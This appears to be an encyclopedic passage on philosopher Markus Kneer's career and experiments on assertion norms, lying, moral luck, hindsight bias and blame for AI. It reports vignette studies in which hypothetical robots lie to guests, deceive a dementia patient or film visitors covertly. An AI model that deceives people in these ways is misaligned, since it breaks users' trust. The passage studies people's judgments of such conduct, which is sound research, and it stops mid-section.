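# Markus Kneer: career, experiments on lying and blame, and work on responsibility for AI

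## Education, posts and method

Markus Kneer is a philosopher and professor of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Graz in Austria. He works in experimental philosophy, which uses experiments and surveys to test claims that matter to philosophical arguments. He studies when ordinary people, and sometimes judges, think a speaker may assert something, who they think deserves blame for a harm, and whether their judgments change when the speaker or culprit is a robot. The questions about people came first, and much of his work on AI takes a type of experiment that researchers had developed for judgments about people and puts an artificial agent into the story, meaning a robot or AI system that supposedly acts or decides for itself.

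### Oxford, Paris and Pittsburgh

Kneer took a BA in Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Oxford, then an MA in cognitive science and a PhD in philosophy at the Institut Jean Nicod, a Paris research centre that covers both fields. The conference biography *Markus Kneer* also lists film study at New York University. FH Joanneum's *TIS SpeakerInnen* (2024) adds Princeton, presumably as a visit, since the conference biography mentions no degree from there.

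After the doctorate, Kneer held a Humanities and Neuroscience fellowship at Columbia University's Italian Academy and a postdoc in the Department of History and Philosophy of Science at the University of Pittsburgh. The Org's online career profile, *Markus Kneer*, dates the Pittsburgh post from August 2015 to August 2017. The profile wrongly places the cognitive science MA at Oxford, so its dates deserve some caution, but these ones fit the publication record. Kneer listed Pittsburgh as his affiliation on *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, a 2017 paper with Bourgeois-Gironde that surveyed professional judges. Mens rea, or "guilty mind", is the legal term for the knowledge, intention or recklessness that makes a harmful act culpable.

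A short profile from Kneer's Pittsburgh years, *Kneer Photo*, lists his main fields as philosophy of mind, philosophy of psychology and moral philosophy, and includes experimental philosophy among his other interests. His listed interests did not yet include AI.

### Zurich and the Guilty Minds Lab

At the University of Zurich, Kneer won an Ambizione grant, which the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) gives to early-career researchers to run their own projects. The foundation's list of recipients, *Ambizione*, includes him among the 90 winners of the November 2017 call, under philosophy, with a project called "Reading Guilty Minds". Philosophie.ch's *Woran forschen PhilosophInnen in der Schweiz in 2019?*, an overview of Swiss research projects, gives the grant number as 179912 (in full, PZ00P1_179912) and the project's dates as 2018 to 2022. Kneer's papers on robots acknowledge the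 grant, but neither its title nor its discipline supports calling it AI funding.

The abstract for Kneer's talk *Guilty Minds and Biased Minds* (Max Planck Institute, 2019), from early in the grant, starts from Coke's principle, a doctrine of criminal law that separates the guilty act from the guilty mind. If the two are distinct, how badly an action turned out should not affect whether the agent knew or intended what would happen. Kneer announced data showing that lay people's attributions of intention, knowledge and recklessness shift with the outcome, which he took to be a problem for the jury system. In this literature, an outcome effect is harsher judgment of the same conduct when it happens to turn out badly.

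The SNSF funding paid for the Guilty Minds Lab, the research group that Kneer founded in Zurich and still directs. He came to work on AI through a second Zurich affiliation, with the Digital Society Initiative, the university's network for research on digitalisation. The University of Zurich's *Markus Kneer* describes him as a research fellow there who worked on ethics and AI and headed the initiative's Digital Ethics Lab. By then Kneer was publishing in philosophy and psychology journals and also in the proceedings of conferences on human-computer and human-robot interaction, which are read by engineers, few of whom read journals such as *Cognition*.

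### The professorship at Graz

The Graz post is in the IDea_Lab (Interdisciplinary Digital Lab), which serves all the university's faculties. According to the job advertisement, preserved in EPWS's *Professor of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the university set up the lab to support a digital transformation that protects democracy, social justice and sustainable development. Its work ranges from basic research on AI to the management of research data and the university's own digitalisation.

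The university wanted a professor for a fixed five-year term to study the responsible development and use of AI, machine learning and big data in business, administration and policy. It suggested topics such as explainable AI, democracy, and technology that modifies people's behaviour. It also expected the professor to attract outside funding and teach in a master's programme called "AI and society". Kneer brought experiments and work on lying and blame, none of which were among the university's suggestions.

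Kneer's start date is slightly uncertain. The advertisement closed on 23 November 2022 and gave 1 January 2023 as the expected first day, which left under six weeks to choose someone. The Org gives November 2023, but its profile has his degrees wrong, and the university's own evidence is more reliable. The University of Graz's call for fellowship applicants, *Marie Curie Postdoctoral Fellowships at the IDea_Lab*, names "Prof. Dr. Markus Kneer" as the supervisor. ISHPSS (2023) sent that call to an academic mailing list on 19 June 2023, under the title *Marie Curie Fellowships at the University of Graz Austria*. The call shows that Kneer had the appointment by June 2023, but he may not have begun work by then, since the fellows would have arrived later.

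As of June 2026, University of Graz's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists two postdocs in the small group Kneer heads. Ritsaart Reimann works on responsibility and trust between humans and AI. Miklós Kürthy, who trained in linguistics, cognitive science and philosophy, studies how people reason about norms and inconsistencies. Levin Güver, a project assistant, has two law degrees from Zurich and is finishing a doctorate at University College London on criminal law, philosophy and psychology. Paloma Puljic is writing a dissertation on trust in conversational AI, and Niels Lilienthal, a student assistant, helps with the statistics.

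### NIHAI

Kürthy, Puljic and Lilienthal work on the group's largest project, NIHAI, which runs from March 2025 to February 2028. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) pays for it through CHANSE and HERA, two European programmes for the humanities and social sciences. Kneer leads it, and the other principal investigators are Markus Christen at the University of Zurich, Izabela Skoczeń at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and Mihaela Constantinescu at the University of Bucharest.

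The University of Graz's project *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* studies how people respond to AI that makes claims. A norm of assertion is a rule for when a speaker may claim something, for example only if it is true, known or well supported. The project members are concerned about the spread of misinformation and the loss of trust in media, science and government, and they predict that conversational AI will make both worse. They are studying what people expect of an AI that makes claims, how they react when it breaks these norms, and whether they keep relying on it afterwards.

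They also want to know what drives those reactions. Circumstances such as the stakes, the AI's role or the model's complexity could make a reaction stronger or weaker. Steps in the person's own thinking could also explain it. For example, people might forgive a chatbot's false claim more readily than a doctor's because they see less of a mind in the chatbot. To test such explanations, the project measures how much agency and mind people attribute to a system.

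The team plans to do all this in several European and non-European languages. Kneer told the University of Graz's news service that developers often tailor AI applications to Western users and Indo-European languages, and that this affects how people use them. Finally, the team plans to write principles for the responsible design and use of conversational AI and test them on Reporter, Polaris News's AI application for lay journalists. The journalist Hannes Grassegger leads Polaris News. A conference on AI assertion took place in June 2025, a few months into the project.

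Two of the NIHAI partners, Christen and Skoczeń, had worked with Kneer before. Christen and Kneer studied whom people hold responsible when an autonomous system does harm, and Skoczeń and Kneer studied outcome effects and hindsight. Michael T. Stuart, a philosopher of science, won an Ambizione grant in the same call as Kneer, for a project in Geneva on imagination in science. Stuart and Kneer then tested, in *Guilty artificial minds* (2021), whether people attribute guilty minds to AI systems. Edouard Machery, of the Pittsburgh department, and Kneer worked on moral luck, or whether chance results can make a person more blameworthy. PhilPeople's *Department Members* also lists *Beyond the Courtroom*, a piece they wrote with Pascale Willemsen and Albert Newen. Juri Viehoff and Kneer compared the moral standards that people set for an AI and for a human in the same situation.

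### How a vignette experiment works

Nearly all of these studies are vignette experiments, in which people read a short story and answer questions about it. The story differs between groups in one or more details. The best-known example is a 2003 study by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable new programme. Half of them read that the programme would also harm the environment and that the chairman knew this and did not care. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the first group, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of the second group said he had helped it intentionally. The chairman's knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories, so the gap has to come from the difference between harming and helping.

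That inference depends on random assignment. If chance decides who reads which version, the groups will resemble each other, give or take, in age, politics and temper, and a difference in their answers traces back to the story. (Random assignment does nothing to make the participants resemble a whole population. An online sample of Americans remains an online sample of Americans, and this is one reason to repeat a study in Germany or Japan.)

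Kneer's studies mostly ask for a rating on a 7-point scale instead of a yes or no, for instance from 1, "completely disagree", to 7, "completely agree". Two things about the ratings matter, and it is easy to run them together. One is whether the groups differ, and by how much. A common measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group:

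*d* = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

If one group averages 5.5 and another 4.5, with a standard deviation of 2, then *d* is 0.5, by convention a medium effect. Both averages in this made-up example are above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so both groups agree on average. Likewise, people can blame a robot less than a human and still blame the robot.

Many of the experiments vary two details at once. For example, varying the agent (human or robot) and the outcome (harm or no harm) gives four versions of the story. The researcher can then test whether a bad outcome raises blame for the human, whether it raises blame for the robot, and whether the increase is bigger for the human. Statisticians call this last comparison, a difference between two differences, an interaction. Detecting an interaction reliably takes far more participants than detecting a simple difference.

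The results can also depend on whether each person reads one version or several. Someone who reads the harmful version alongside the other can notice that the agent did exactly the same thing in both, and may decide that consistency requires the same rating. Which design better reveals what people think is open to dispute.

Preregistration guards against mistaking chance results for real effects. The researchers post their hypotheses, sample size, rules for excluding careless participants and planned tests before they collect any data. If researchers run ten independent tests where no real effect exists, with the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Preregistration can't fix a badly written story, though. If participants fill a gap in the plot with an assumption the researcher did not intend, they are answering a different question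 from the one the researcher meant to ask.

### What a folk concept can and cannot settle

Such surveys can, at best, describe a folk concept, which is a concept as ordinary people use it rather than as a philosopher or lawyer defines it. How useful that description is depends on the argument it is used in. Some philosophical theories claim to describe ordinary practice, and survey results bear directly on these. For example, a theory of assertion may rest on the premise that speakers find it improper to claim what they do not know. If speakers do not find this improper, that is evidence against the theory.

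Bias is harder to establish in judgments about guilty minds. Kneer calls it a bias if people attribute more knowledge to an agent when the outcome is bad, but the ratings alone can't show that it is one. That requires a standard of correct judgment, which the 2019 talk took from the law, in the form of Coke's principle. Someone who rejects the principle could accept all the ratings and still deny that anybody had made a mistake. Bauer (2024), in *Experimental Philosophy of Law*, reproduces the abstract of a later talk in which Kneer distinguished two possibilities: people may apply a legal concept in a biased way, or they may simply have a different concept from the lawyers'. One way to make progress is to ask people whether the outcome ought to matter. If they say no, but their ratings still shift with it, error looks like the better explanation.

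A traditional philosopher may object that untrained people are careless with concepts and that experts would do better. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde tested this by surveying judges. If judges responded like everyone else, that would show that legal training does not remove the effect, but not that the judges are right.

High ratings are also ambiguous in experiments about robots. A participant who agrees that a robot "knew" about a danger may believe that the robot has a mind, or may mean only that the system contained the information, much as people say that a thermostat "thinks" it is cold.

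The last of NIHAI's aims is to produce principles for design. Survey data can show what people expect of chatbots, but it can't by itself establish what developers should do. If people turn out to hold chatbots to a looser standard than human speakers, a developer could conclude that chatbots need only meet that standard, or that users need a warning because they have become less cautious. The ratings would fit both conclusions, so choosing between them requires an argument about what speakers owe their listeners.

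## When people may assert something, and whether a robot can lie

To assert something is to claim that it is true. Philosophers disagree about the rule that governs assertion. Some hold that speakers should assert only what is true, and others, more strictly, only what they know. A third group thinks a justified belief, meaning one held for good reasons, is enough even if it turns out to be false. A few require only sincerity.

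An example from the NIHAI project separates these rules. As the University of Graz's news service tells it, a passenger asks at an airport counter where the flight to Paris leaves from and hears "Gate 42". The clerk might be guessing, wrongly. The clerk might say it because the Paris flight normally leaves from there, which could be wrong today (suppose that it is). The clerk might guess and happen to be right, or might simply know. The rules permit different answers:

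| Rule | Wrong guess | Usual gate, but wrong today | Lucky guess | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say only what is true | no | no | yes | yes |
| Say only what you know | no | no | no | yes |
| Say only what you justifiably believe | no | yes | no | yes |
| Say only what you believe | if the clerk believes it | yes | if the clerk believes it | yes |

Under the truth rule, the lucky guess is acceptable and the clerk's wrong answer based on the usual gate is not. Kneer told the news service that most people judge the other way round. They disliked both guesses, and they counted the answer based on the usual gate as successful communication even if it was wrong. For a human clerk, these judgments match the justified-belief row.

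### The knowledge rule and Kneer's experiments

The knowledge rule has long been the most popular among philosophers, partly because of how people talk. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd, and "How do you know?" is a natural reply to almost any claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* points out a weakness in the second argument. "Are you sure?" is just as natural a reply, so the same reasoning would show that speakers need certainty.

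Kneer's *The norm of assertion* (2018) tested the rules in four online experiments with Americans. In one of them, 337 people read about June, who is at a station when a friend on the phone asks her the time. The platform clock shows 5.30, so she concludes that it is 5.30. In one version the clock works. In another it stopped weeks ago, but by coincidence it is 5.30. In the last, the clock has stopped and the time is 4.18.

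The coincidence makes June's belief true and well supported, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. Only 38% of participants said she knew, but 95% said she should tell her friend it was 5.30. When the clock was wrong, 21% said she knew and 65% still said she should say it. When participants were asked instead whether it was appropriate or permitted for her to say it, 85% said yes.

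Kneer found much the same with a story about Bob, whose friend Jill drove a Buick for years but has switched to a Mercedes without his knowing. The experiment had 350 participants. Among those who read this version, 90% thought it appropriate for Bob to say that Jill drives an American car, though only 14% thought he knew it. Kneer also asked whether Bob's belief was justified, and the answers closely matched those about whether he should say it. In a third experiment, 297 people rated a story about yoghurt on 7-point scales, and justification again predicted their judgments about what was appropriate to say better than truth or knowledge did.

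Those results left open whether sincerity alone might make an assertion acceptable. In the last experiment, 149 people read a story in which an elderly woman at JFK airport asks Carlos for the gate of the Paris flight. He says gate 24, either because the departures monitor lists it or because he has a hunch. His answer was acceptable to 93% of participants when he relied on the monitor, but to 16% when he relied on a hunch, although 85% in the hunch version agreed that he believed what he said.

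A departures monitor and a hunch are extremes, though. Most claims rest on something in between, such as a clerk's memory of the usual gate, and the experiment can't show how much evidence is enough. Some philosophers think this depends on the stakes, so that "There is no cheese in this curry" needs better support if the guest has a deadly allergy than if they merely dislike cheese.

*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) repeated the stories about Bob and Carlos with native speakers in the three countries. Kneer recruited 1,091 people, 495 for Bob's story and 596 for Carlos's. The table gives the share who thought the speaker could properly make the claim.

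| Claim | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, but with good reasons (Bob) | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| Read from the departures list (Carlos) | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Based on a hunch (Carlos) | 12% | 7% | 2% |

At least three-quarters of the participants in each country thought that Bob should make a false claim. They were therefore not applying a rule that permits only true claims, or one that permits only known claims, since nobody can know something false. Truth still mattered somewhat, since more people approved of Bob's claim when it was true. On misinformation, Kneer concluded that people object less to false claims as such than to claims made with a disregard for the truth. He also thought it too early to speak of a universal norm, and called for studies in small-scale societies.

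### How defenders of the knowledge rule reply

One way to defend the knowledge rule is to accept the ratings but deny that they count against it. Timothy Williamson, the rule's best-known advocate, argues that a speaker like Bob acts reasonably but still breaks the rule, just as a driver with a faulty speedometer can break the speed limit without deserving blame. Participants who call Bob's claim appropriate may only be excusing him. The problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that we can't tell from an intuition alone whether it is about the rule or about excuses, so once a theorist can reclassify the inconvenient ones, it becomes hard for any survey to support a theory, including the knowledge rule.

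John Turri, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo whose own experiments had favoured knowledge as the norm of assertion, criticised Kneer's method in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*. He pointed out that participants could answer "yes" or "no" on whether Bob should make the claim, but on knowledge they had to choose between "really knows" and "merely believes", a contrast that makes people less willing to say that someone knows.

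Turri recruited 201 people and gave both questions the same type of answer options. When Bob's claim was false and the options were plain, 93% said he should make the claim and 60% said he knew it. When the options were contrasting, such as "actually should" against "only thinks he should", the figures were 22% and 2%.

The objection is good, and it weakens Kneer's comparison between knowledge and assertion. But a gap of 33 points remains with plain options, and the 60% is hard to take at face value, since Jill drives a Mercedes. Some of those people were probably answering from Bob's point of view, as Turri suggests. Turri also defends a milder rule than the one Kneer attacked. He thinks knowledge is a central norm of assertion that allows exceptions, much as parents should pay attention to their children but break no rule by sleeping. In his false conditions, 28% of participants said that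 Bob should claim something he didn't know, which fits more easily with a rule that has exceptions than with a strict one.

Turri's follow-up, *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, reports a more awkward result for Kneer. In one experiment, a guest asks Maria, a collector, whether she owns a certain Rolex, and she checks her very accurate inventory, which lists it. Of 210 participants, 93% of those who read that the inventory was right said she should tell the guest she owns it, against 19% of those who read that it was wrong. A second experiment asked whether her evidence justified her in saying so. With plain answer options, 98% agreed when the claim was true and 40% when it was false, so people may not separate justification from truth as much as the justified-belief rule requires.

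Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann's explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, is that "should" can mean either what a rule requires or what would serve the speaker's aims. Maria presumably wants to give her guest a correct answer, so a false claim would not serve her aims. When Marsili and Wiegmann changed Turri's stories to bring out the first meaning, most people accepted false claims made for good reasons. Reuter and Brössel (2018), in *No Knowledge Required*, also found support for justified belief. But the ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because Kneer's cross-cultural study also asked what Bob "should" say, and at least 75% accepted the false claim. Why people treat Bob and Maria so differently remains unclear. Kneer's case is strongest on what speakers are permitted to say, where even Turri calls his evidence interesting.

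### Three marks of a lie

A speaker who asserts something while believing it false breaks even the sincerity rule. Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021) starts from three marks of a typical lie:

- The statement is false (falsity).
- The speaker believes it is false (untruthfulness).
- The speaker intends to deceive the listener (intention to deceive).

A statement can be a lie without having all three marks. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested every combination of the marks in eight stories. People's judgments of whether a statement was a lie depended most on untruthfulness and least on falsity. When a speaker tried to deceive someone with a claim that happened to be true, 70% of participants said that the speaker was lying. Whether lying requires an intention to deceive is also disputed, because of bald-faced lies. For example, someone whose affair is common knowledge at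 the office may deny it to colleagues without any hope of fooling them.

A robot can obviously produce false sentences. Kneer argues that it could also be untruthful in a thin sense, if it represents a sentence as false and produces it anyway. An intention requires a goal and a representation of how the action serves it, and he thinks a machine might have both. It was an open question whether ordinary people would agree, and even if they thought a machine could lie, they might refuse to blame it for lying.

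### Ken the receptionist

Kneer's story takes place at a London hotel, where Ken works at the reception desk. Half the participants read that Ken is an experienced employee, and the other half that he is an advanced robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her, so he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. Mary is in her office in one version of the story, but in the other she has just gone out on errands, so Ken's statement is true by accident.

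Kneer recruited 399 Americans online and kept 333 after preregistered exclusions. Each read one of the four versions and said whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, and whether he did deceive the guest. They also rated how much blame he deserved on a scale from 1 to 7.

When the statement was false, 92% said that the human lied and 92% said that the robot did. When it was accidentally true, the figures were 75% for the human and 64% for the robot. This difference was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read the true versions, so a real gap of 20 points is still possible. More people attributed an intention to deceive to the human than to the robot in the true version, and that difference was significant. Kneer's summary that the concept of lying applies to robots "in just the same way" fits the ordinary lies well but is a little too strong for the accidental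 truths.

When Ken's statement was true, fewer than 20% of participants thought he had actually deceived the guest, yet most still called it a lie. They evidently judge a lie by the attempt to deceive. Blame did not differ significantly between human and robot, and both were blamed less when the statement happened to be true.

Kneer concluded that ethicists and legal scholars should consider whether norms, standards or even laws ought to restrict deceptive robots in some domains. He worried that if people blame the robot, those who use it for deceptive marketing or political smears might seem less guilty than they are. The Ken experiment shows that people will blame a robot, but Kneer didn't ask about Mary or the hotel, so it can't show that their share of the blame shrinks. He relied on separate experiments with Stuart for that.

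The experiment also used a single story, with low stakes and a rather ordinary lie. The story states that the robot, Ken, "knows" Mary's routine and "thinks" she is in her office, so readers don't have to decide whether a machine can have beliefs before they call its statement untruthful. The result shows that people apply the concept of lying to a robot described as having the beliefs of a human receptionist, but not that they would attribute those beliefs to a real machine.

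The paper also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so few participants can have had much experience talking to a fluent machine. Kneer mentioned chatbots that spread false claims about politicians and companies, but his participants judged an imaginary receptionist. The story told them what the receptionist was thinking, while people who get a false answer from a chatbot today have no such explanation. Kneer asked for replications with other stories, with pictures of more and less humanlike robots, and with physical robots in a laboratory.

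*Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a later study of other kinds of deception, in which Andres Rosero and colleagues gave 498 people one of three stories. In one, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her late husband will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot films a visitor without her knowledge. In the third, a shop robot falsely complains of pain while moving furniture. Participants were most accepting of the lie to the patient, because it spared her distress, and least accepting of the hidden filming.

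Participants in Rosero's study also tended to blame the robots' developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable. This doesn't contradict the equal blame in Kneer's study, because Rosero's team asked whether anyone else was responsible and Kneer did not. That question may well prompt people to think of a culprit. Still, the result suggests that participants who blame a robot in a story with no developer might spread the blame if given the chance.

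### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

All of this assumes that a machine can make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that language models can. On their view, an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and others must be able to sanction it when it breaks the norms. The outputs of a model that has only learned to predict text do not have that function. Further training for correctness may give them that function, but others still could not sanction the model.

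As *Chatting with Bots* (2024) by Williams and Bayne explains, Butlin and Viebahn accept in their argument about sanctions that users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings of credibility shape them during training. But a clerk who keeps sending passengers to the wrong gate will lose the passengers' trust and probably mind losing it, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are in a comparable position. Williams and Bayne find the objections to chatbot assertion weighty, but also think that the case for it deserves to be taken seriously.

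Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that present-day language models can assert, but for a different reason. When people pass on knowledge in the ordinary way, the speaker cares about getting things right for the listener. Almotahari calls this discursive respect and argues that it creates a duty to respect the speaker in return. Nobody owes present-day language models such respect, so they lack the ability to speak cooperatively, which assertion requires.

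Opponents can reply that what chatbots do is close enough to assertion. When an airport loudspeaker announces a gate, passengers learn the same thing in the same way whether an employee or a computer produced the words. Almotahari calls the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion", and answers that quasi-assertion either depends on cooperation, which a language model can't offer, or is a different way of passing on knowledge from assertion.

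Kneer can largely stay out of this dispute. He concedes that robots may lack intentions in any demanding philosophical sense, but thinks this matters little in practice, because people's own ideas about minds determine how they treat robots. That is a fair defence of his experiments. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, people who call the robot Ken a liar may be making a mistake, but the mistake still affects whom they trust and blame. This does not show that robots really lie. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that an AI system can generate assertions on behalf of a person. A chatbot at the airport might then be speaking for the airline, which can suffer sanctions.

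### Stricter standards for chatbots

In a preliminary study, the NIHAI team put the Gate 42 question to more than 3,000 people. According to the University of Graz, participants forgave a human clerk who had a good reason for a wrong answer, but they considered an exchange with a chatbot successful only if the information was fully correct. If they realised that a chatbot might be giving false information on purpose, they lost all trust in it. People may therefore apply something like the knowledge rule to machines, although Kneer has argued for years that they don't apply it to each other.

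This is consistent with the Ken experiment, in which people judged the human and the robot alike, because Ken was trying to deceive and a mistaken clerk is not. One possible explanation is that people think of a chatbot as they do a departures board. If the board shows the wrong gate, people don't ask whether it had good reasons.

The finding calls for caution because the university's account gives no percentages and does not describe the chatbot version of the story in detail. "Successful communication" is also a different measure from the one in Kneer's earlier studies, because a passenger at the wrong gate may feel that the exchange failed without thinking that the speaker broke a rule. The team has yet to publish the full results. HERA's *NIHAI*, the funding programme's summary of the project, lists papers comparing norms of assertion for chatbots and humans as in preparation.

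Kürthy and Kneer have released a preprint called *The Concept of Fake News*. According to HERA, they ran preregistered vignette studies that varied whether a story was true and whether it deceived readers about its source. Falsity and deception each independently made people more likely to call the story fake news, and deception could do so even when the content was true. Similarly, most people called Ken's accidentally true statement a lie.

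Kürthy and Kneer found that political differences in what people called fake news largely disappeared after accounting for how reliable each person thought the source was. They infer that people across the political divide share a concept of fake news but disagree about which sources to trust. If so, agreeing on a definition would do little to settle arguments about particular stories.

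## Blame, bad luck and the guilty mind

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, ranks kinds of guilty mind, or mens rea, by seriousness. The worst offenders cause harm on purpose or know that they will cause it. Reckless people knowingly take a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligent people are unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it. Most of Kneer's experiments on bad luck are about negligence, which is an odd kind of guilty mind because it consists of failing to think of the risk.

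### Moral luck

Sally and John drive home equally drunk. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John arrives without incident. Since Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised the puzzle of moral luck in the 1970s, philosophers have generally assumed that people blame Sally more than John, and that they also accept a principle of control, on which nobody deserves blame for what they can't control. The puzzle is that these two commitments conflict, since neither driver controlled where the child was.

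Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested whether people blame the unlucky more. In one of their stories, Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a full bath while she answers the phone. She comes back five minutes later and finds him drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people each read about only one of the mothers. Those who read about Anna gave higher ratings for wrongness (*d* = 0.44), blame (0.39) and above all punishment (0.79).

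Another 95 people read about both mothers. Of these, 87% blamed Anna and Beth equally and 89% thought their conduct equally wrong, but only 64% gave them equal punishment. The results were similar for a toymaker who fails to test a new paint for lead. Among 320 people who read both endings, 83% blamed the lucky and the unlucky toymaker equally and 55% gave them equal punishment.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle does not arise, because most people, on reflection, don't blame the unlucky more. About three-quarters of a further group, who read no stories, also agreed in general terms that luck should make no difference, which suggests that the result isn't just due to people wanting to look consistent when they compare two stories. But anyone who thinks that punishment should follow blame still faces a puzzle, because at least 28% of participants in the toymaker experiment must have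 blamed the two men equally and still punished them differently.

A defender of the original puzzle can also accept all these percentages. A driver who has killed a child feels guilt that a lucky drunk driver does not, and other people treat the two differently. If the puzzle is about those reactions, people's answers when they compare two stories don't remove it.

### From a flood to a judgment of negligence

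In ordinary life, and in court, people usually learn only one ending. To find out why a bad ending raises blame, Kneer and Machery asked 566 people what the mother in the bath story knew and how likely an accident had been. Ratings of her knowledge were almost the same for both endings. But people who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for those who read that he was fine. They also agreed more strongly that his mother should have seen the danger. (In the 2019 talk, Kneer had announced that attributions of knowledge shift too, so which judgments move probably depends on the story.)

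These results suggest that a bad outcome makes the harm seem to have been more likely, which makes the person seem more negligent, and so people blame them more. The first step is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tested the chain in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In the main story, Ms Russel runs a strawberry farm beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes it won't flood this year, so she spends the money for flood protection on her workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

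Kneer and Skoczeń found no significant effect of the outcome on blame after accounting for the ratings of probability and negligence. For punishment, about two-thirds of the effect remained, so people seem to punish for the harm itself and not only for the carelessness. But all participants rated probability first and blame later, and some may have adjusted their later answers to fit the earlier ones. Changing the probability and testing whether blame changes too gives better evidence.

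Kneer and Skoczeń did this by telling one group that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. They asked another group to estimate the risk before learning the ending. The table gives the effect size (*d*) for the difference in responses between the two endings.

| Judgment | No help | Own estimate beforehand | Expert's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
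| Probability from the farmer's point of view | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk beforehand helped a little at most, since none of the reductions was statistically significant. When participants were given the expert's figure, the gap in negligence shrank along with the gap in probability, as the chain predicts. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that expert testimony cancels out the hindsight bias. This is slightly too strong, because the gaps of 0.25 and 0.28 could be real even though a sample of 169 was too small to confirm them, and over half the participants still put the probability above 5%.

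Showing people both possible endings and then telling them which one happened also nearly halved the gap in blame, from 0.94 to 0.48. Five further experiments, about a driver who speeds through an intersection, had similar results.

Other studies support the role of negligence. Nobes et al. (2023) traced most of the outcome effect on blame to people's judgments of negligence, but also found a strong direct effect of outcome on punishment. According to *They should have known better*, most participants punished a driver heavily only if she had been negligent and the outcome was bad.

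It is harder to say whether people are making a mistake. Someone who reads only that the river flooded has learned something about the river, and might reasonably raise their estimate of the risk. Kneer and Skoczeń reply that about 80% of people who read both endings side by side gave the two farmers probabilities within five points of each other. That doesn't settle the question, because those readers had seen the same situation end both ways and had no reason to rate the risks differently. Kneer and Machery's better reply is that negligence depends on the risk at the time of the decision. Ms Russel could not have known about the flood when she chose the kitchens. So people may be reasonable to revise the probability but mistaken to call her more negligent because of it.

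### An algorithm to advise judges

In an article from the University of Graz, Kneer says that judges deciding on early release, for example, may overestimate the chance that an offender will commit another crime because the offender has already committed one. He also describes a museum visitor who accidentally knocks over a vase. The visitor will probably face no consequences if the vase is a cheap copy, but could face a large fine or even prison if it is a valuable original. Kneer considers this difference unjust because the visitor didn't mean to do it in either case.

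He thinks AI could evaluate statistics quickly and questions of guilt soberly. Lawyers and computer scientists would develop an algorithm together to advise judges, but humans would still have to make the final decision and take responsibility for it.

The flood experiments give this proposal some support, because an algorithm that reports a risk would serve the same purpose as the expert witness. They also suggest that some judges would not fully accept the algorithm's figure, though the participants were members of the public and judges may respond differently. The early-release example differs somewhat from the flood, because a past crime is evidence about future crimes, and a judge goes wrong only by giving it more weight than the statistics support.

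Statistics can't settle the case of the vase. In these experiments, between a third and a half of the people who compared both endings still gave different punishments. Kneer and Skoczeń infer that the ordinary concept of punishment depends partly on outcomes, and that only the size of the effect may involve a bias. Designing an algorithm to ignore the vase's value would mean taking a side in a disagreement about justice.

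The obvious objection to the proposal is that the algorithm's data may be biased. Records of reoffending list arrests and convictions, not crimes, so if the police watch one group more closely, its members will look more dangerous than they are. An algorithm trained on such records could replace a judge's hindsight bias with a prejudice that is harder to notice because it is expressed as a number. Kneer does not discuss this in the university's article. Leaving the decision to a judge helps only if the judge can tell when the algorithm's advice is wrong, and a judge who could do that reliably would need the algorithm less.

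### Human, company or robot

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes an experiment by Hong and Williams in which participants read about a parole decision based on racist assumptions. Participants blamed the decision-maker equally whether it was a human or an AI. Many philosophers would find this absurd, because blame seems to require someone who can show ill will or feel guilt. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people blame machines because they attribute guilty minds to them.

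In their story, Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co., and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Either a dry season leaves the water badly polluted and many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody suffers. After exclusions, 513 Americans each rated one of the twelve versions. The sample and main results are the same in the preprint and the published paper.

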